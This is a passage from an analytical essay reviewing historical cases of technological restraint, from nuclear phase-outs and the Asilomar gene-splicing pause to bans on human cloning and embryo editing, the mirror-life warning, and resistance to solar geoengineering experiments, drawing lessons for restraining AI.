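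China has kept building reactors. The Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* counts 112 Chinese reactors in operation, under construction or approved in 2026. The United States had 94 in operation and none under construction. American restraint did not spread to China, which started out with technology imported from France and other countries. Heninger's claim that American rules held back nuclear research worldwide may still be true of new reactor types, but it is not true of the number of plants.

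### What countries gave up

Heninger estimates the effect of replacing a fifth of the US electricity supply, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year, with nuclear power. He starts from a price of about $150 per megawatt-hour for new American nuclear power and assumes that construction accounts for 80% of it. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. At Korean construction costs, the price would fall to about $60, which he takes to be $20 cheaper than coal and about equal to gas, so his estimate depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power would replace.

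| Estimated gain per year | Replacing coal | Replacing natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | $16 billion | Marginal |
| Less climate damage | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution avoided | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity by 2022, so the middle column amounts to replacing all of it. No American builder has shown that it could reach Korean costs under better rules, so the $16 billion is best read as the gain if regulation was the only problem.

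Heninger's figure for Italy, €1.8 billion a year, has a weaker basis. Heninger derived it from the government elected in 2008, which said that leaving nuclear power had cost over €50 billion. That government was trying to justify new reactors at the time.

The German evidence is much better, because Germany closed existing plants that were cheap to run. It did so for political reasons, while the economics of the plants had not changed. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions. They ran it with and without the closures and took the difference as the effect of the policy.

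Their working paper, which covers closures up to 2017, puts the fall in nuclear production at 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, net imports about 10 and gas about 8. The economists combined each plant's extra emissions with published estimates of the damage from pollution, and estimated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total social cost of about $12 billion, mostly from the deaths. A second method, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants, produced an estimate of the damage to health about half as large. The peer-reviewed version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. It still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile.

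*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, fewer than a rate of 1,100 a year since 2011 would imply. Even the lower figure is a large number of deaths to result from closing working plants, yet the public seemed content to accept them. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) mentions a 2015 survey in which 81% of German residents supported the exit. He suggests that people find a nuclear accident easy to imagine, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

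Makarin and colleagues offer by far the largest estimate. They calculate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* explains that the calculation assumes the earlier trend in construction would have continued, and counts 389 plants that were not built as a result. The American figure is hard to believe, since orders there had ended eight years before Chernobyl. The economists themselves say that readers should not take the estimate literally. Their smaller finding is more convincing: with few new plants opening, democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and such reactors have more accidents.

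Most of these losses fell on people who breathed the air, not directly on the governments and companies that made the decisions. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the German exit cost nuclear plants $1.6 billion a year in operating profit but raised profits at coal plants by about $0.7 billion. The four firms that owned the reactors also owned many fossil fuel plants, which probably softened their opposition. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues found that donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress increased after Chernobyl and became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. Some of what looks like social restraint may therefore have been the fossil fuel industry helping to hold back a competitor.

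### The revival and how long restraint lasts

By 2026 many governments had changed their minds. More than thirty countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by mid-century, and the United States aims to quadruple its own. South Korea had suspended its planned phase-out by 2022. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and later that year Italy's government approved a draft law that would allow reactors again. In the United States, an executive order of May 23, 2025, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months. Makarin and colleagues had put the usual wait at six or seven years.

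Demand from AI is one reason for the change. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investing in nuclear power for their data centers, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the closed reactor at Three Mile Island once its owner restarts it. *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the revival serves AI almost exclusively. That claim is hard to reconcile with the energy security and climate goals that also drive the revival. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the same institute, object that the order on the commission uses a supposed AI arms race to justify exposing the public to more radiation.

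The American pause is hard to date exactly. Heninger writes that the country built no new nuclear plants from 1978 to 2023, but he admits that he is counting from the start of one plant to the completion of another. Work at Vogtle began in 2013, so the gap between construction starts was thirty-five years. A Tennessee reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016. Italy has had no nuclear power since 1990. Heninger believes that most historical pauses that held worldwide lasted about fifty years, but nuclear construction never stopped worldwide.

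Countries held back from nuclear power for decades without a commitment that bound later governments. Merkel's government weakened Germany's planned exit from nuclear power, then restored it after the Fukushima accident. Italy's leaders were planning new reactors when the same accident revived the opposition. Without a disaster at that moment, both countries might have changed course much sooner. In the United States, the pause owed more to costs than to any single decision, and a new policy doesn't remove those costs at once. A president can order faster approvals in a day, but the industry still needs builders who have finished a reactor recently, and very few of those exist outside Asia.

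## Gene splicing, human cloning and heritable genome editing

Nuclear power had a large industry behind it by the time most of its opponents organized. Biologists have several times tried to set limits much earlier, when only a few laboratories, or none, could use a technique. Their best-known attempt, a pause on gene splicing in the 1970s, held but lasted only about seven months. The limits on cloning people and on editing the genes of embryos have lasted for decades, though it is harder to tell how much anyone gave up by accepting them.

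### The pause on gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. A biologist puts the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was combining DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumors with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He described the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, recounts that about eighty people there sat up until midnight discussing the hazards over beer.

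The standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that bacteria carrying tumor genes might put laboratory workers at risk. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put his hybrid DNA into bacteria, but he held off on further experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

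By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance, and other laboratories began asking for the materials. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up.

Berg and ten other scientists, including Baltimore, Boyer and Cohen, answered with a letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974, titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about work with other animal DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated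 risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might have to wait or never happen.

The letter also laid out how the pause could end. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with matching containment. It recommended starting strictly and adjusting the rules as evidence came in. A few experiments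 stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants also wanted laboratories to use bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab, so that safety would not depend entirely on people following procedures.

The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They assigned every type of experiment one of four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
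|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout, so that air flows in rather than out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit |

Each experiment also had a biological containment level. EK1 allowed the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened strain, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to feed the weakened strain to animals to confirm that it was safe.

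Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected. The NIH used the amendment procedure in the guidelines to loosen them substantially at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special approval.

### Why the pause held, and what it cost

The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, despite protests from many scientists. The field was small, and the researchers who were furthest ahead had signed the letter. Once the guidelines existed, the NIH could enforce them by withdrawing money, since it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. British officials had a working party on the subject by January 1975, and a European advisory committee sat from 1975 to 1980, so researchers could not count on finding looser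 rules abroad.

Commercial pressure was weak. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with the ban on editing human embryos, notes that scientists recognized gene splicing's great potential for industry. But in early 1975 the technique had no practical application, and nobody had products or shareholders to protect. Frontier AI companies have products and shareholders, and they don't depend on a public agency for most of their money.

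The pause probably did its supporters little harm. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their collaborators got bacteria to make human insulin. The containment rules that followed the pause were more of a burden. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available" and slow the search for a way to control cancer. In 1978, a Harvard group competing with Genentech to make insulin had to take its experiments to a military laboratory in England, because its use of human DNA required a P4 facility. Genentech was using DNA that chemists had assembled from scratch, which the rules did not cover.

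Congress passed none of the proposed laws, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and adopted an ordinance in 1977. The National Library of Medicine also states that no local laws passed, which is wrong. So the scientists who governed themselves knew that politicians might take over.

As evidence about AI, the case supports the fairly modest claim that researchers can agree to postpone specific experiments for a few months, without a treaty or a law, when they know what they are waiting for. The researchers in this case never tried to slow molecular biology as a whole, and it didn't slow much.

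### Human cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had put the nucleus of an udder cell, which contains nearly all of the cell's DNA, into an egg without its own nucleus. Dolly was the only lamb born from the 277 eggs they made this way.

Many governments moved quickly to prevent reproductive cloning, the use of this method to produce a baby. President Clinton barred federal money for it within weeks and asked private researchers to hold back. European countries opened a treaty protocol against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain passed a ban in 2001. China's criminal code now covers implanting a cloned human embryo, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The United States still has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed bans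 in 2001 and 2003, but the bills would also have outlawed research cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for their cells without starting a pregnancy, and the Senate did not pass them.

The United Nations did not ban human cloning, although people who think AI can be restrained sometimes say it did. France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and hardly any government wanted to defend the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also cover research cloning, which Britain, China and several other countries intended to allow. After more than three years of disagreement, the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead of a treaty. It passed on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human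 dignity and the protection of human life".

Such a declaration is not binding. The close vote, however, understates how much governments agreed, because many of those that voted no objected to the language on research but were willing to ban the cloning of babies. Negotiators were close to a treaty on that ban, which nearly everyone supported, but lost it by trying to settle the research question at the same time.

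Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, puts human cloning first in his list of technologies that humanity could have pursued and chose not to. He uses the list in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) to argue that governments should cap the compute that goes into AI models. The restraint on cloning has been widespread and lasting. Almost thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody is known to have cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have done so in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

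It is much less clear that many people wanted human cloning. Most infertile couples can already use in vitro fertilization (IVF), donated eggs or sperm, or adoption. Someone who hopes to get back a dead child would instead get a new baby with the same genes. Companies legally clone pets, livestock and polo ponies, but the business has remained small. A country that permitted human cloning would have gained no obvious advantage over its neighbors.

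The method was also dangerous. When Chinese researchers cloned macaques in 2018, they transferred 181 embryos made from adult cells, and only two monkeys were born alive. Both died soon afterward. The team's two healthy clones came from fetal cells, which an adult who wanted to be cloned could not supply. Even a doctor with no moral objection would have had good reason to refuse to clone a person. The taboo may have discouraged research that could have made cloning safer, but demand was so weak that the case is poor evidence of societies giving up a technology they wanted.

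### He Jiankui and the law on edited embryos

Heritable genome editing had a clearer medical purpose, and somebody did it. Researchers adapted CRISPR for gene editing in the early 2010s. It cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's repair machinery can rewrite it. Doctors already use it on patients. A sickle cell treatment that American regulators approved in 2023 changes blood cells and affects only the patient. But a change to an early embryo can reach every cell of the future person, including eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

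In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) gives their names as Lulu and Nana. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists objected that the technology was too new for human reproduction and that the change amounted to enhancement (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

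China's criminal code did not mention edited embryos at the time, and legislators added them afterward. A later national guideline prohibits editing embryos for reproduction. Under it, officials could consider clinical research only after scientists had dealt with safety and society had reached a broad consensus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*. He Jiankui has left prison and continues gene-editing research without government support, as Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

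The punishment probably deterred others, but no authority prevented the births. Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans, and some had urged him not to go ahead. The public found out only after the twins were born. Verification was weak even though the work needed a clinic, embryos and willing parents.

Most countries with rules on heritable genome editing forbid it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) lists 75 countries that prohibit it, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permits it. Many other countries have no law that addresses it.

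The American ban depends on a rider of about a hundred words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for roughly a decade. The rider stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos, and nobody can legally start a pregnancy with one without the agency's permission. It lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, said the rider had "held a line" and allowed time for discussion. Patents are a second barrier. The Broad Institute licenses several CRISPR technologies and forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans.

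### Repeated calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. They suggested that governments commit to the moratorium for perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow clinical use if it gave public notice, assessed the technique openly and found broad agreement among its people. Laboratory research that led to no pregnancy could continue throughout. Governments never adopted the plan as an international agreement.

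In 2023, the organizers of an international summit in London found that nobody had yet shown heritable editing to be safe and effective. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine asked for a ten-year moratorium. They repeated the call that November because companies were entering the field, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The Alliance represents companies that develop gene therapies for people already born, and another scandal over edited babies could hurt their business, so there are commercial interests on both sides.

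Safety is a serious obstacle to editing embryos, as well as an argument against it. CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, and sometimes the cell repairs the cut badly. Newer methods make fewer such errors, but they may still change only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may be fine when others are not. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos in the laboratory, told Undark that a well-funded company could solve the problem for specific conditions within a few years.

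Progress has continued in the meantime. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) describes new work from Columbia University on base editing, which rewrites DNA without cutting both strands, and calls for a temporary moratorium because the science is moving so fast. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued for waiting at least ten years, citing safety, unresolved governance and a lack of medical need.

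### Companies that want to go ahead

By late 2025 at least three American start-ups had shown an interest in editing embryos for use in pregnancies. Preventive, the best funded, started with about $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, immediately launched a successor, Origin Genomics. The third start-up, Bootstrap Bio, advertises intelligence and height as well as health.

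Some of these companies are considering places where American rules do not apply. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates. A co-founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States. Companies could move this work abroad, but so far they have mostly talked about it. According to *Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, He Jiankui's experiment remains the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births. Preventive describes its work as preclinical.

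Estimates of how soon the technology could be ready differ widely. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that with good funding "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, guessed three to five years that same month. The three societies that called for a moratorium in 2025 thought it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Much of the gap arises because Berry was talking about implanting an edited embryo, while the societies were talking about knowing that it was safe.

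The Berkeley meeting took place at Lighthaven, which serves as a base for the LessWrong community. One of the organizers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and that a more intelligent next generation might have a better chance of preventing this. So at least one person who fears AI is working to end a restraint that others cite as a model for restraining AI. His plan also requires AI progress to be slow or to be slowed, since children born in the 2030s would not be doing research until the 2050s.

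### Did countries converge without coordinating?

Grace's claim that countries shun human genetic modification without explicit coordination, although it would make them more competitive, needs some qualification on both counts.

There has been a fair amount of explicit coordination. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) notes that the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, bans heritable editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it. Scientists have also held three international summits, and the World Health Organization convened a committee on governance. Still, Grace is right about the countries that matter most. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the convention. The United States adopted similar restrictions through a budget rider, and China did so through its criminal code. Germany had already outlawed changes to the human germline in 1990.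 No government held back because a rival had promised to do the same.

The economic value is more doubtful. Parents who each carry one faulty copy of a gene for a recessive disease pass on two faulty copies to about a quarter of their embryos, so a clinic can usually test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing is the only way for a couple to have a healthy child genetically related to both of them when every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that there are fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States, and described even that figure as probably too high. There might be thousands of such couples with sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa, but they are unlikely to attract investors seeking a large return.

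Berry drew the commercial conclusion and told the Berkeley meeting that heritable modification was "only for enhancement". Any competitive advantage would have to come from enhancement, and nobody has shown that it would work. Intelligence depends on many genes as well as on upbringing, and experts doubt that editing could do much for it. Even if it could, a government would wait twenty years or more for the first edited workers, so countries that did not edit embryos gave up no advantage they could have gained soon. AI companies, by contrast, can sell a new model within months of training it.

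Public opinion does not easily explain the restraint either. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The taboo applies more to a particular method than to the wish to influence a child's genes, since American companies already sell tests that help parents choose among IVF embryos. Armstrong has invested in one of these companies.

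Even so, this is a real case of restraint. Very different governments have discouraged a technology that some patients want and some investors would fund, and only one scientist is known to have gone ahead anyway. But the restraint has not yet been tested by a safe and effective product. If one of the start-ups develops one, the next few years will be a much better test than the last thirty.

### A warning about mirror life

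The newest case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has created. Many of the molecules of life can take either of two mirror-image forms, left-handed or right-handed, and living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such organisms could threaten other life on a very large scale and argued that nobody should create them. At least one of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists in many countries have since taken up the question.

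*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that by 2026 some scientists were campaigning to ban or heavily restrict research on mirror life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) nevertheless finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect. Individual mirror molecules are useful and could lead to new medicines, so scientists have to decide how far research may go from making valuable molecules towards making a dangerous organism.

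Mirror bacteria come closer than embryo editing to Grace's example of people not eating sand. Anyone who built them would share the danger with everyone else and gain little that the molecules alone could not provide. Scientists also gave the warning early, when they thought the technology was at least a decade away and no company depended on it. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) still described mirror organisms as hypothetical. Nobody can build one yet, so agreeing not to has meant giving up very little, and it is too early to say whether the agreement would survive once a laboratory could.

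## Solar geoengineering and human challenge trials

Unlike mirror life, solar geoengineering and COVID-19 challenge trials could have been tried with fairly ordinary equipment. Opponents of each mostly held back the research needed to gather the evidence that would have justified wider use.

### Cheap cooling and its hidden costs

Solar geoengineering research has mostly focused on stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread tiny particles through the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, to reflect some sunlight back into space. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2026) compares it to large volcanic eruptions, such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which temporarily lowered global temperatures.

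AI Impacts estimates that solar geoengineering would directly cost $1–10 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the $1–10 trillion it thinks the world might gain. It also allows for indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year, from weaker solar power and possibly poorer crop growth. At the top of that range, the benefit would be ten to a hundred times the total cost, which is still an excellent return if the estimate of the benefit is right.

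The direct cost may understate what a government would have to pay at the start. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Wake Smith describes a version of solar geoengineering that would cool only the poles. Several northern airports would have to double in size, and Chile and Argentina would each need a new one. This would cost about $15 billion before any cooling began, and Smith concludes that only the largest economies could afford it. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. If so, only a handful of governments would have to show restraint, which is easier to maintain than if any small state or billionaire could act alone.

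Scientists disagree more sharply about the risks. AI Impacts considers them much smaller than the risks of letting climate change continue. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) recounts that four climate scientists, including Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, argued the opposite in June 2026. They warned that a program would have to continue for a century or more, because stopping it would bring back the suppressed warming very quickly. The effects would also vary by region, and Talati notes that researchers remain unsure how the particles would affect monsoons, farming and ecosystems. So much of the relevant research has never been done that AI Impacts' confidence is hard to justify.

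### The taboo and the 2006 paper

Scientists wrote about reflecting sunlight as early as the 1960s, but by AI Impacts' count they published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published a paper calling for research into the idea. Many atmospheric scientists had opposed its publication. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, acknowledged that their reasons were sincere but "not wholly scientific", according to VQR. Before the paper appeared, Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeler at NASA, dismissed the proposal as "unlikely to gain much traction".

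By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year on solar geoengineering. A single prestigious author had apparently broken a norm that had lasted for decades, so even an effective taboo among scientists can be fragile.

Most of the new work was computer modeling, and resistance to outdoor experiments continued. AI Impacts attributes this partly to funding. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and climate scientists write the United Nations climate panel's reports, which do not recommend experiments. Government funders seem to follow their advice. Environmental groups campaign against the few experiments researchers propose, working with Indigenous groups where they can.

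### The SCoPEx balloon

The best-known of these experiments was the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, which Harvard researchers proposed in 2014. They wanted to send up a balloon carrying instruments and propellers, release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, and measure how the plume mixed and spread. The aim, according to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, was to improve computer simulations. Talati, who sat on the project's advisory committee, points out that a typical plane flight emits more material than the experiment would have released.

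Harvard set up that committee in 2019 to advise on safety, law and public engagement. The team then planned a flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021, which would have tested only the equipment and released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of northern Europe, campaigned against it, and the committee recommended suspending the flight until the Swedish public had been able to discuss it. The project's researchers, whom the Keutsch Group had brought together, said they fully supported the recommendation.

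Accounts differ on who cancelled the flight. Talati says the researchers did, SRM360 says the Swedish government did, and Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* credits the Swedish Space Corporation. The Swedish state owns the corporation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Harvard's SCoPEx balloon never flew. The project would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock announced in March 2024 that the principal investigator, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment and that researchers would probably use the platform for unrelated work. Keutsch turned to laboratory work on alternative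 particles, with a 2024 grant.

A less open approach did no better. Also in 2024, a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds over the ocean. The organizers checked that the experiment was legal but told the public only after it had started. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

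### Untested, so unsafe; unsafe, so untestable

AI Impacts thinks opposition to outdoor experiments has done more than anything else to prevent the use of solar geoengineering. Large countries seem unwilling to cool the planet without first measuring the benefits and risks in such experiments. Korzekwa, summarizing the case for AI Impacts, notes that people oppose the experiments partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, and that their opposition is the reason nobody has.

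The circle is real, but it does not describe the opponents' reasoning well. Few of them can have thought a kilogram of chalky dust would hurt anyone. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), the climate scientist Katharine Ricke attributes the anxiety to what such experiments "will lead to next and next and next". On that view, it makes sense to stop a harmless experiment to prevent a later, dangerous one.

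A small experiment such as SCoPEx might have improved simulations of a plume, but it could not have shown what decades of injection would do to the Indian monsoon. Fully testing that would require something close to deployment. Volcanoes provide some evidence, but the effects of a single eruption are too brief to settle the question.

Opposition may not be the only reason the evidence is missing. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) complains that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. She blames teams and funders for pursuing separate questions in no particular order, and proposes a roadmap of 45 research activities. The two explanations are compatible, since a field that struggles to get public money will also struggle to plan.

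### Private money, public programs and bans

Restraint on solar geoengineering has weakened considerably since SCoPEx ended. It had already partly failed in 2022, when a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulfur dioxide over Baja California without asking permission. The company sells "cooling credits", each of which pays for releasing one gram of the gas. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023 in response. Miller reports in *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that the company had launched close to 80 balloons by 2024, though many climate scientists doubt that they achieve anything. AI Impacts wrote in March 2023 that nobody was doing outdoor experiments, which was true of experiments designed to measure something, but Make Sunsets had already released the gas outdoors.

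Stardust Solutions, a more serious venture, is developing its own reflective particle, which it hopes to patent and sell to governments. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Talati criticizes the company for working outdoors without independent oversight and for telling the public almost nothing about that work. She fears that if researchers cannot succeed openly, companies and militaries will do the work in secret. This is a form of leakage, although it comes from private investors more than from foreign rivals. Protesters could stop Harvard because the university cared about its reputation and had promised to consult people, but they have much less influence over a company that already has its investors' money.

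Public money is returning too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding 22 projects, including five small outdoor experiments, and Talati now sits on the committee overseeing them. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik, which Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant coming-out for the field. Two former government insiders say in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) that officials in the United States and the European Union are privately considering the technology.

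Opponents have also organized. In 2022 a group of scholars called for an international agreement against the use of solar geoengineering and against public funding for developing it, and within about two years more than 500 scholars from 67 countries had signed. The idea of "non-use" is gradually becoming normal in the debate, according to *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* (2026), but it has clearly not stopped the funding.

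Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida prohibit geoengineering, and legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills to ban it in the latest session, one of which passed. *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the bills largely to the false belief that aircraft already spray chemicals to control the weather. Florida's law therefore bans something that was not happening there, but it would also stop a future experiment. The Federation reported in November 2026 that Alaska had moved away from a ban and toward permits and oversight.

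### Has anybody wanted to use it yet?

Geoengineering is a weaker example of restraint than the trillions in benefits suggest, because most of those benefits lie in the future. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it. The particles would take effect within months or years, and the costs of warming are not yet very high, so a government loses little by waiting. He thinks this does not explain the lack of research. That seems right, because research takes decades and a government that may want the option in 2050 has reason to start early.

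It is also unclear who would gain enough to act. AI Impacts went through the candidates:

| Actor | What it could gain | Why it might not act |
|---|---|---|
| Large country | About $10 billion a year, net | Unknown risks; possible conflict with other countries |
| Coastal city | Less flooding | Levees cost about the same or less |
| Oil company | Continued demand for its products | A backlash could close important markets |
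| Group of countries | Most of the trillions | They would have to agree on a controversial program |

Only the last actor could capture most of the value, and it does not exist yet. The gain for a large country is about as big as the upper estimate of the direct cost, so a moderate error in either figure could remove much of the country's incentive. Stardust's investors are betting that this will change once the heat becomes unbearable. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies are already pursuing solar geoengineering for strategic advantage. If that continues, those holding back will soon face the kind of competition that AI companies face now.

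### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, so they need far fewer people and less waiting.

Nobody has abolished human challenge trials. Edward Jenner used one to test his smallpox vaccine on a boy in 1796, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. Josh Morrison, who founded a group that campaigns for such trials, described volunteering for one in *Why I Chose to Get E. Coli* (2025). AI Impacts counts challenge trials as restrained because they are rare compared with how useful they could be.

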